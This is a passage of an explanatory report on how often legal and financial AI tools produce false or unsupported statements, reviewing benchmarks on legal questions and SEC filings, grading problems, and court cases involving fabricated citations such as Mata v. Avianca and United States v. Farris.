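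Das and colleagues also report "strict" rates, which count only claims that the sources contradict, but these rates are hard to trust. When the legal expert checked a sample of GDPR claims, RefChecker had detected one of seven real contradictions, and almost all of its other contradiction labels were wrong. For BM25 with GPT-5 on CIVIL, the strict answer-level rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate of 8.3%. If contradicted claims are a subset of hallucinated ones, as the definitions imply, the strict rate can't be higher than the ordinary rate.

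One of the comparisons between models may also be unfair. With BM25 search on CIVIL, the retrieved passages contained about 65% of the reference answer in the runs with Llama and Mixtral and about 90% in those with GPT-4 and GPT-5. This share should depend on the search and hardly at all on the model. Llama and Mixtral, the open models, may have received worse passages, which would explain part of their high error rates in these runs.

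### The same systems on an expert's questions

An outside legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, half on each law, for six of the systems. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held up, and Llama did still have the highest rates. But BM25 with GPT-5, the best system on the original CIVIL questions, rose from 8.3% on those to 33.8% on the new ones, tying with one of the Llama systems. The 95% confidence intervals are about 5–14% and 24–45%, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. E5 with GPT-4 did best on the new questions for both laws.

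The questions are a more likely cause. GPT-4 wrote the first set from the text of the laws, which may have made the right passages easier to find and use. The expert's set also had many more questions with a false premise. One such question from the first set asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. On the expert's false-premise questions about GDPR, hallucination rates ranged from 11.5% for E5 with GPT-4 to 53.9% for BM25 with Llama.

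### Invented cases across ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues, whose list of citation faults appears in the first section, also tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They collected real court filings that contained hallucinated citations and worked out what prompts could have produced those filings. One prompt asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay the court fees she says she can't afford. The researchers gave 92 such prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT.

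The models had no legal database to search. They produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o release is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

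These figures are lower bounds because they include only non-existent cases and mismatched names. The prompts came from filings where AI had already made errors, so they may be harder than average.

Newer models also cite more cases per document. At the experiment's overall average of about 11 citations per document, a rate of 6.57% means about seven bad citations in every ten documents, compared with one or two at 1.23%. They also cite less famous cases, which are harder to check. Obscurity alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.1's higher rate, though, since the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases.

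Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this experiment on later models. The closest test is the Thai one by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, who also asked 33 models to answer from memory and checked whether the statute sections they cited existed. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%, and the worst open model invented 53%.

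The best current models have therefore almost stopped inventing sections of Thai statutes. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about American cases. Sections usually have consecutive numbers, so a wrong guess within a real law will often match a section that exists. A case citation is harder to guess because the name, volume and page must all be right.

A model can also cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 5,140 citations from 15 models. Only 1.6% were to laws that didn't exist, but 45.2% were to real laws that didn't support the claim. A check for invented laws alone would have caught about one in 29 of the bad citations. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90.3% of its citations right.

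Web search reduces hallucination, but it did not eliminate it in the models of early 2026. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 950 questions in four fields. The 250 legal questions included 200 from the test by Magesh and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Across all four fields, about 30% of its claims contained hallucinations with web search and 60% without. The models often found a suitable source and then added details that were not in it. Their error rates also rose as conversations went on, because early mistakes carried over into later answers.

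### A system in use at an investment fund

Most of these experiments used systems that nobody relies on for work. An exception is Alban, an assistant that an international investment fund uses for due diligence, the investigation of a company before buying or investing in it. The fund may have to go through more than 100,000 documents in a few weeks. Alban runs on GPT-4 and retrieves 15 passages per question. Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues tested it in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025), when it had more than 50 active users.

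The researchers loaded 300 documents from an IT consultancy and wrote 121 questions on finance, staff and technology. Alban can give different answers to the same question, so they asked each question 20 times, in a new conversation each time. In a trial, the accuracy for a single question stabilized only after about 20 repeats.

Martinon and colleagues first tried to split the answers into single facts, as Das and colleagues did. Human graders found this extremely laborious, and language models missed about half of the facts. The check of RefChecker's claims covered only the claims RefChecker had extracted, so it would not reveal missed facts. Martinon and colleagues graded whole sentences instead, and marked a sentence as hallucinated if any part of it did not follow from the cited sources.

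By this standard, 12% to 20% of sentences contained a hallucination, depending on the topic. The errors were spread over nearly all the answers, unlike in the tests on GDPR and CIVIL. In one answer, Alban presented a consultancy's 2017 activity rate as the figure for 2019. Yet the source identifiers were correct in 99% of sentences. A vendor could truthfully advertise that Alban's links work, even though about one sentence in six contains an unsupported statement.

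Alban also responded to questions whose answers were not in the documents. On harder questions, it sometimes switched from French to English. Only 32% of its answers about technology contained no irrelevant material.

The rates come from about 140 hand-graded sentences per topic, which gives a margin of error of around 7 percentage points. Martinon and colleagues hoped to narrow that margin by having GPT-4o grade all roughly 10,000 sentences, but its grades matched the human graders' too rarely to help much.

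### What carries over to a commercial product

A buyer can't use any of these rates as an estimate for Lexis or Westlaw. Das and colleagues searched one law at a time, which is much easier than finding the right case among millions. But commercial products have citators and newer models, and some run several searches per question. The ChatGPT figures apply even less, because a product that looks up every citation in its own database should catch nearly all the errors Liu and colleagues counted. Those figures are more relevant to people who draft court papers in an ordinary chatbot.

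The effects of changing one part are more likely to carry over. GPT-5's answer-level rate on GDPR was 20% with one search method and 36% with the other, so two products running the same model can have quite different error rates. A vendor can also change its product's error rate by updating only the search. The size and sometimes the direction of these effects will differ from product to product. On CIVIL, switching from BM25 to E5 made GPT-5 worse and GPT-4 better.

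If changing the questions can quadruple a system's error rate on the same law, a commercial product with a low error rate on its vendor's questions may have a higher one on a buyer's questions.

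## Experiments on company filings and financial questions

Many financial answers are easier to grade than legal ones because they are numbers that anyone with the right filing can recompute, whereas lawyers can disagree about whether a case supports a point. But a filing contains thousands of numbers, and a tool can be badly wrong without inventing anything if it takes one from the wrong column, period or company.

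Most of the experiments use reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mainly annual reports (10-Ks) and quarterly reports (10-Qs). Some researchers give the model the right pages, and others make it search for them.

### A wrong growth rate made of real numbers

Here is part of an invented 10-Q from a packaging company, in millions of dollars:

| | Three months to 30 June 2025 | Three months to 30 June 2024 | Six months to 30 June 2025 | Six months to 30 June 2024 |
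|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 260 | 250 | 505 | 490 |
| Cost of sales | 169 | 165 | 330 | 323 |
| Operating expenses | 52 | 50 | 102 | 99 |
| Operating income | 39 | 35 | 73 | 68 |

Suppose an analyst asks how much second-quarter operating income grew from a year earlier. The correct answer is 39/35 − 1, or 11.4%, but the tool reads the six-month columns and reports 73/68 − 1, or 7.4%, citing both cells. As with the toolmaker's revenue in the first section, searching the filing for the figures won't expose the mistake, and neither will repeating the division, because the figures are there and the division is correct. Someone has to compare the column headings with the question.

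The same statement allows several other wrong answers:

| Mistake | Figures used | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 against 35 | 11.4% |
| Wrong column (six months) | 73 against 68 | 7.4% |
| Wrong row (revenue) | 260 against 250 | 4.0% |
| Wrong comparison (first quarter of 2025, which is 73 − 39) | 39 against 34 | 14.7% |
| Wrong base (increase divided by the 2025 figure) | 4 out of 39 | 10.3% |
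| Different accounting basis (leaving out a $3 million restructuring cost in 2025) | 42 against 35 | 20.0% |

The 20.0% is wrong here because the question asked for operating income as it appears in the statement. It could be right if an analyst wanted "adjusted" profit, which many companies publish and which leaves out one-off costs.

If a tool makes a unit error and reads millions as thousands, every amount is a thousand times too small, but the growth rates are still right because the error cancels out. A test with only growth questions would miss this fault.

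The choice of accounting basis can reverse a conclusion. One sample question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, a test of AI models on analysts' questions, is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates if they spend less than a minimum share of their premiums on medical care, either 80% or 85% depending on the plan. Centene's medical costs in 2020 were 86.2% of its premium revenue, which is above both minimums, but 83.1% of its premium and service revenue combined, which is below the 85% minimum.

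### Reading a number from the right section

FinanceBench, published in 2023, was an early test on real filings. It tested 16 combinations of models and set-ups on 150 questions, with the answers checked by hand. GPT-4 Turbo with a search system either answered incorrectly or refused to answer on 81% of the questions. The models tested are now long out of date. On Vals AI's harder test, the best model scored about 65% in October 2026.

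*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can recover a number hidden in a real annual report. The numbers came from the section of the 10-K in which managers discuss the year's results, in reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024. The model received a sentence with one number missing, the sentences before and after it, and all the section's tables with the line introducing each one. Zhang and colleagues kept a number only if three language models agreed that this material was enough to work it out, which left 2,406 numbers from 453 companies.

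FAITH therefore tests a model that already has the right section. It does not test search or a finished product. The numbers fall into four levels of difficulty. A lookup means copying one cell, and a comparison uses one metric in different periods or categories, as a growth rate does. The third level combines two metrics, as in a profit margin, and the fourth needs three or more metrics or a chain of calculations. These are the error rates for four of the 16 models:

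| Model | All | Lookup (1,606) | Comparison (635) | Two metrics (135) | Three or more (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 17.4% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 8.2% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.8% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.0% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 46.7% | 90% |

Claude's 17.4% is probably a misprint, since its overall rate implies about 4% on comparisons.

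Zhang and colleagues conclude that difficulty is what mainly separates the models, and that even the best ones fail on 10–20% of the hardest calculations. But that level had only ten items, so 10–20% means one or two mistakes. Gemini and Llama also made fewer errors on two-metric calculations than on lookups.

The expected pattern is clearer in a smaller set of 300 numbers that financial experts sorted by hand. GPT-4.1's error rate rises across the four levels, from 6% on lookups to 12%, then 27%, then five wrong out of eight. The pattern may be less clear in the larger set because Zhang and colleagues took each number's level from the models that recovered it. Of the 2,406 numbers in that set, 20 have no level, apparently because no model got them right.

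FAITH grades the number and the unit separately, and an answer that omits the unit fails even if the number is right. Gemini got the number wrong only 2.2% of the time, so most of its 8.1% error rate came from units. Claude got the number wrong 4.2% of the time, so a buyer who cares mainly about wrong numbers would rank Gemini above Claude, the reverse of their overall order. Llama often got the scale wrong, for example by writing $150 for $150 million. Zhang and colleagues calculate that correcting scale errors alone would raise its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

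Some of the test questions may also be flawed. In a trial, financial experts reviewed 287 numbers that all three models had labeled recoverable and judged that 11 (3.8%) were not. If the larger set has the same share of flawed questions, those questions could explain much of Claude's 4.4%.

Some of the wrong numbers came from reasoning errors. One hidden number was the $20.2 million that a property fund paid for 90% of a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million, leaving out the money the venture had borrowed. Gemini found in a table that the reporting company owned 18.1% of the property and that its share of the mortgage was $7.2 million. From these figures it calculated a total mortgage of $39.7 million, subtracted that from the price and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million, which gave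 the correct answer of $20.2 million.

### Comparing companies and years

Analysts rarely read only one section of one report. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 7,500 questions on 2,472 filings from 43 companies, with 2,500 questions for each of three tasks. The first task covers a single section of a filing. The second compares companies in the same year, for example how a building materials maker and a diagnostics firm each described the effects of COVID-19. The third follows one company across years. A language model drafted the questions and reference answers, and people checked each one.

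Three language models graded the answers. A "correct" answer is complete and has no factual errors. A "partial" answer omits something important but has no factual errors. An "incorrect" answer contains a factual error or a contradiction, and a "failure" is empty or off topic. The share of incorrect answers is the closest measure to an answer-level hallucination rate. The table shows that share alongside accuracy for models that received the right passages. Fin-R1 is an open model trained for finance.

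| | One section: correct | One section: incorrect | Companies: correct | Companies: incorrect | Years: correct | Years: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 15.4% | 43.6% | 28.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 15.2% | 28.9% | 32.5% | 32.3% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1% | 16.5% | 3.1% | 14.8% | 8.2% | 12.6% |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 59.9% | 9.7% | 62.4% |
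| Human experts | 92.4% | 0.7% | 82.7% | 2.5% | 85.9% | 1.6% |

GPT-5 was about 43% accurate on all three tasks, but the share of its answers with a factual error nearly doubled from the single-section task to the company-comparison task. On every task, that share was more than ten times the experts'.

Average accuracy across all 17 models fell from 28.8% on single sections to 14.4% across years and 10.1% across companies. Fin-R1 had the best score of any model on single sections but did far worse on the other tasks, so a vendor that tested it only on single sections could truthfully advertise it as the most accurate model. On company comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 had a lower share of incorrect responses than GPT-5, but only because 61% of its responses were failures. Of its remaining responses, 38% were incorrect, compared with 29% for GPT-5.

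Jiang and colleagues sort the errors into 13 types, in four groups: search, writing, finance and understanding the question. "Hallucination" is one type in the writing group and covers errors such as made-up figures, company attributes and trends. Wrong periods, wrong units and wrong formulas are separate types in the finance group. These also produce false statements, so they are hallucinations in the sense used here. A vendor that used the narrower definition could leave out most of the mistakes in the packaging example.

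In one published error, a model correctly recalled that a region's shares of revenue were 70% and 65% but swapped the years, which turned a fall into a rise. In another, the model attributed a different company's improvement in cash to the company Cadiz, whose own position had worsened.

The counts by error type are less reliable than the examples, because Jiang and colleagues kept any error type that at least one of the three grading models assigned, so one grader's false alarm adds to the count. By these counts, misreading the intent of the question made up 35% of the errors on questions across years, and using the wrong period made up 5%. The misreadings often occurred because the model listed each year's facts instead of describing the trend.

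### When the model has to search

Jiang and colleagues also took 500 questions from each task and made the systems search for the passages, then gave the model five of the results. GPT-5's best accuracy fell to 26.2% on single sections, 10.8% across companies and 18.8% across years. The search methods were basic, and on single-section questions the best one put the right passage among the first ten results only 45% of the time. A commercial product with a well-organised database should do better, so these figures are a poor guide to how well such a product would perform.

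The results do show how a change that raises accuracy can also add false answers. Here are GPT-5's single-section results with two of the search methods, each followed by a second program that reordered the results:

| Search method | Correct | Partial | Incorrect | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 21.6% | 30.4% | 22.6% | 25.4% |
| Embeddings trained on financial text | 26.2% | 34.2% | 39.6% | 0% |

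Embeddings produced 23 more correct answers out of 500 than keyword search, but also 85 more incorrect ones. With keyword search, GPT-5 often gave no usable answer, which wastes an analyst's time but is less likely to put a false number in a spreadsheet.

Vals AI's finance agent benchmark makes the search harder because the model has to find the filings itself. It can search the SEC's database and the web, extract information from the pages it opens, look up share prices and use a calculator. It has up to two hours per question. The models run in Vals AI's own software, so the benchmark doesn't test finished products. This version is FAB v2, on which Thomson Reuters' Thomson model scored 38.96%.

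Each answer is graded against a list of weighted checks. Some are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers without which the answer is useless, and an answer that fails one scores zero. Otherwise the answer earns partial credit. Vals AI runs each model three times on 450 private questions and averages the results.

In the results of 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.88%. GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, scored 57.85%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53.54%. So a product built on a famous model won't necessarily do better on filings. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the test with v2.1.

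The best scores varied widely by type of question. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest on analysing earnings, at 84.8%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest on extracting and calculating reported figures, at 81.8%. The best score was 52.0% on comparing companies' valuations, which involves adjusting for items in footnotes, and 34.5% on financial modelling. An analyst might reasonably trust a tool with the first two kinds of work but not the last two, and could not tell this from the overall score of 65%.

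Vals AI also reports how often an answer passes every check, and the best result was 55.79%. As with Harvey's task scores, the share of answers that failed at least one check, about 44%, is not a hallucination rate.

Models have improved faster on Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark than their scores suggest, because v2 has harder questions and tighter numerical tolerances. The Decoder reported 48.3% for OpenAI's o3 when the benchmark first came out. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led v1.1 with 64.37%, almost the same as the October leader's score, but it scores only 51.51% on v2.

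An answer can pass a checklist even if it reached the right number through a faulty derivation. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the steps of the derivation as well as the result, on 928 questions written by experts. The steps include the choice of source, period and accounting definition, so this grading can catch the problem with the six-month columns in the packaging example. The best system scored 58.8%. The authors work at OpenAI and at Rogo, which sells AI tools to financial firms.

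### Checking a figure against its source

One way to address all these errors is to record where each figure came from. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open research prototype that does this. A small model classifies the user's question, then ordinary Python code does the calculations and stores each result as a note with its source. A language model, Mistral-7B, writes a short answer from the notes and cites them. Finally, a program checks that every cited item exists and that every number in the answer matches a note. The researchers tested these parts both separately and together.

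The researchers had good reason to use Python code instead of the language model for the arithmetic. On its own, Mistral-7B got 29 of 100 financial calculations right, and in one case reported a 9.44% fall as a 6.83% rise. GPT-5 got 49 of 50 right. The Python code made no errors and costs almost nothing to run, so a vendor has little excuse for arithmetic mistakes.

On 6 November 2026, the researchers asked the full system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. It answered that revenue was $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from the previous quarter. The calculation was right and every number matched a note, but the notes came from a sample file about AMD, a different chip company. The answer also left out margins and cited a passage that did not contain the claim. When asked about the tone of Alphabet's annual report, the system again answered about AMD. Both answers passed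 the automatic check.

This happened because the researchers had not yet connected this part of the prototype to real filings. A finished product is unlikely to have exactly that fault, but a check of this kind will pass any answer that faithfully copies a note about the wrong company or year.

In a controlled experiment, Rajpurohit and colleagues took 60 questions about filings, changed the key figure in each source passage by roughly a fifth to a quarter, and had Mistral-7B answer from the altered passages. Checking the answers against the altered passages caught 35% of the errors, while checking them against the originals caught 77%. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model tested on 40 questions, where the same checks caught 68% and 90%.

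The 77% catch rate is a best case, since a working product would first have to find the correct original. An answer passed the check if its figure appeared anywhere in the original passage, so the 23% of errors that got through must have been real figures that answered a different question. This is the packaging problem again, and to solve it the check also has to compare the company, period and metric.

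In principle, much of that information is available. Companies tag the figures in their SEC filings with machine-readable labels, in a format called XBRL, that identify the company, period and unit. Rajpurohit and colleagues plan to check answers against these labels. A tool could still choose the wrong label, but a program could at least flag a six-month figure in an answer about a quarter.

Asking the same question several times could not replace checking the answer. When the researchers sampled five answers from Mistral-7B, average agreement among the answers was 55% with the original passages and 59% with the altered ones, while the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to zero. The answers based on altered passages agreed because the model had read the same wrong figure each time.

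### No score for the products analysts buy

None of these experiments tested a named financial research product. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide from August 2026, concludes that no public benchmark gives a product score that a buyer can rely on. AllMind had not submitted its own product to any of the tests it reviewed.

Some general assistants have had outside tests as finished products. *FinSearchComp Benchmark* ranks chatbots with web search on financial questions. In its 2025 results for global data, Grok 4 led with 68.9%. It answered 87.3% of questions about current data correctly, but only 51.2% of those that required a complex search through historical data. Subscribers to a financial database might expect a smaller gap, because historical data is much of what they pay for, but these results can't confirm that they would get one.

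Vendors' own scores don't supply the missing evidence. The spreadsheet company Sourcetable advertises a score of 100% on a Vals AI finance benchmark (Grosser, 2026, *We Scored 100% on the Finance Benchmark. Here's What That Actually Means*). A subscriber could try the 27 public questions from Finance Agent v2 on any product, but the vendor may have tuned the product to them. Even without tuning, a perfect score on 27 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

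### When more than one number is right

The simplest way to grade a number is to require an exact match with the reference answer. That would mark "$1.23 billion" wrong if the reference is "$1,230 million", so most tests allow some tolerance, which can also cause errors.

FAITH rounds the answer and the correct figure to the precision of the less precise one before comparing them. An answer of $300 million would therefore match the packaging company's revenue of $260 million, because 260 rounds to 300. Rajpurohit and colleagues accept a calculation if it is within 0.1 or within 1% of the right value. That is sensible for a profit margin of 15%, but if earnings were $0.30 a share, an answer of $0.39 would pass despite being 30% too high.

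A strict scoring rule can reject a sound calculation. In the shopping centre question, Gemini was the only model that got credit, and it matched the reference only because of a small rounding error. It put the mortgage at $39.7 million, but 7.2 divided by 0.181 is 39.8. Carrying the unrounded figure through gives $20.1 million, which FAITH would mark wrong. The inputs in the filing are rounded, so any answer from about $19.7 million to $20.5 million is consistent with them.

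Restated figures are a harder problem, because a tool can cite a real filing for either number. Suppose the packaging company sells a division in 2026 and removes it from the earlier results it reports for comparison. Revenue for the second quarter of 2025 was $260 million in the original filing but is $240 million in the new one. Only the $240 million is on the same basis as the 2026 results. If second-quarter revenue in 2026 is $252 million, the continuing business grew by 5.0%, but a tool that uses the original figure will report a fall of 3.1%. A fair question has to specify which version to use, or the grader has to accept either if it is clearly labeled.

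Some questions look factual but depend on interpretation. The sample answer to the Centene question was that the company owed no rebate on a consolidated basis, and it passed every check. But according to the same answer, the minimums apply plan by plan, and Centene had recorded $238 million in 2020 and $294 million in 2025 as payable under the rules for one group of plans. A "yes" answer that cited those amounts would be defensible but might still fail the checklist.

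Forecasts and recommendations have no reference answer when the tool gives them. Deep FinResearch Bench, one of the tests in AllMind's guide, instead grades whole research reports for quality. Professional analysts scored 2.84 on its four-point scale, and AI scored 2.31. A reader can learn little from these scores about false statements, but a grader can still check the facts behind a forecast. Suppose a tool predicts that the packaging company's operating income will grow by another 7.4% next year because it grew by 7.4% this quarter. Nobody can yet call the prediction false, but a grader can already mark the figure for this quarter as false.

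## What court records and public incidents show

Court records contain errors from real work that got past the people using the tools. The records are good evidence of what can go wrong, and a few identify the product, but they don't show how often any product makes these errors.

### How cases come to light

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawsuit against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

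Opposing lawyers often find the false citations, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. In one Texas brief, the only real case was one that the other side had supplied. Opponents have a strong reason to check citations, but an error won't appear in a public decision if nobody notices it or the judge doesn't mention it.

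Damien Charlotin began collecting court decisions involving AI hallucinations in April 2025, using referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He had found 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out cases where this was only alleged, with some exceptions that he calls a judgment call.

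Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of the database from 12 October, when it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers for 587. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton count filings instead of decisions. They combined the filings they found with Charlotin's data and reached a total of more than 1,000, so adding their total to Charlotin's would count many incidents twice. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reported that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October.

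It is unclear whether the problem is still growing. Liu and colleagues describe steady growth, but their chart shows a cumulative total, which cannot fall. Charlotin's quarterly counts fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. His database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but it had only 117 from the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older decisions. The third-quarter count will probably rise too.

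### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is an unusually clear record of errors in work done with a specialist tool. Steven Howe, a publicly funded lawyer, was appealing a drug offender's sentence, which the trial court had increased because of his client's leadership role.

The judges became suspicious because the file name of Howe's main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. One supposedly came from the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and the others from *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges looked for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a mix-up of sources was unlikely.

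The brief also misrepresented both cases. It claimed that the court had reversed a sentence increase in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court did reverse an increase, but because of a counting rule unrelated to Howe's appeal. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although that defendant had conceded that he had.

The court established all of this by reading the sources, but the account of how the errors got into the brief comes from Howe. He told the court that a staff member had uploaded district court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours. He used the same process for the reply brief. He admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft adequately.

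The file name supports Howe's account, but the opinion doesn't describe the original draft or any usage logs, so it doesn't show exactly which words CoCounsel wrote or whether the product displayed a warning. If Howe's account is right, CoCounsel produced invented quotations and misstated cases, and Howe made the mistake of filing them.

All three cited sources exist, so a check for invented cases would have passed them. The court held that this did not excuse Howe. It refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

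### Two lawyers who trusted a safeguard

A court fined a lawyer $3,500 and ordered him to inform the bar after he relied on Lexis+ AI, though the record of this case is much thinner. His filing, as quoted by LLRX, called that reliance "grounded in the platform's reputation and its explicit assurance of citation accuracy".

The LLRX article doesn't name the case or describe the faulty citations, so it's unclear whether they were linked. LexisNexis had promised only that linked citations were free of hallucinations. If the faulty ones had no links, the product could have made a serious error without breaking that promise. The lawyer could also have added or changed citations after using the tool.

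The details of a case against the insurer State Farm come from lawyers' filings, not from a court's findings. A homeowner sued the company over repairs after a fire. At a court conference in August 2026, her lawyers pointed out false citations they had found in State Farm's filings, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*.

Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, then confirmed that eight filings contained seven citations to nonexistent cases, as well as wrong case names and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Robinson had used Irys, an AI tool for lawyers. She wrote that she had wrongly believed that it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations internally. The lead lawyer wrote that he had not known about the AI use.

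Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Irys offers a citation check as a separate function. Irys's documentation describes case searches that use CourtListener, not Westlaw. Brinsa cautions that this doesn't establish which features Robinson had at the time.

If the citation check was available and she didn't run it, that was her mistake, but the invented cases would still count as the tool's errors if Irys produced them. This also affects measurement. Testing the product with the check always on could produce a low error rate that wouldn't apply to a lawyer who assumes the check is automatic and gets unchecked output.

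### Which tool made the error

Most entries in Charlotin's database don't identify the AI tool. Of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 321 labeled "Implied" and 145 labeled "Unidentified". Charlotin uses "Implied" when a court suspects AI but nobody has admitted using it (quoted in Burton, *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*).

Only 117 of the 587 entries name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Pfefferkorn's earlier analysis, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, covered 114 American cases up to October 2025, and the tool was known in 34. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw tools in six, Lexis tools in three and CoCounsel in one, with some cases involving several tools.

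A record may name a product that didn't cause the error. One lawyer whose nine case citations were all wrong had used Grammarly, ProWritingAid and Lexis's citation checker, according to the National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025). Lexis's checker may have missed the errors, but it probably didn't invent the citations. Pfefferkorn lists one case each for Grammarly and ProWritingAid, so this is probably one of her three Lexis cases.

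Several tools can also contribute to the same document. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer admitted sending colleagues an outline that relied partly on CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, according to the ABA Journal, but his admission doesn't establish which tool produced the false citations. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer listed Casetext and vLex among her sources, and the court did not determine where the errors came from, according to Vaquill.

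Lawyers may also name an expensive legal product to show that they took care, but prefer not to name a free chatbot. If so, legal products make up a larger share of the named tools than of the tools that caused errors. This is a guess about motives, but about 80% of the entries don't name a tool, so even a small bias could change the ranking.

### Why incidents don't give an error rate

Calculating an error rate from incidents requires knowing how many times people used the tool, and court records don't contain that number. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* cites 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts in 2025. Next to that, 1,492 American incidents over several years look rare. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". His view carries some weight because he has developed a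 citation checker and might benefit if the problem were bigger.

But dividing one number by the other doesn't give an error rate, because a single lawsuit can have dozens of filings, Charlotin also covers state courts, and nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. AI use is also growing, so incidents could increase even while the tools get better. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

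In this hypothetical comparison of two tools, lawyers catch 90% of the drafts with a false citation before filing, and a quarter of the filings that still contain one lead to a court decision that mentions the error.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted in a year | 200,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of drafts with a false citation | 1% | 5% |
| Drafts with a false citation | 2,000 | 400 |
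| Bad filings after lawyers' checks | 200 | 40 |
| Public incidents | 50 | 10 |

Tool A produces bad drafts at one-fifth the rate of the other tool but has five times as many incidents, because lawyers use it 25 times as often. The number of incidents also depends on how carefully lawyers check the drafts. If they trust Tool A more and catch 80% of its bad drafts instead of 90%, its incidents double from 50 to 100 with no change in the tool.

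The same problem weakens a vendor's argument that lawyers should use professional products because public chatbots have caused many incidents. Thomson Reuters makes this argument for CoCounsel, citing rulings that federal judges withdrew because of errors from public AI tools. Professional products may well be safer, but the incidents can't show this, because far more people use ChatGPT and many of them have no legal training.

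Critics of the vendors can read too much into a single case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) states that RAG-based legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, and cites *Farris* as an example. *Farris* supports the claim that such systems make errors in real use, but not those rates, which come from the 2024 test by Magesh and colleagues.

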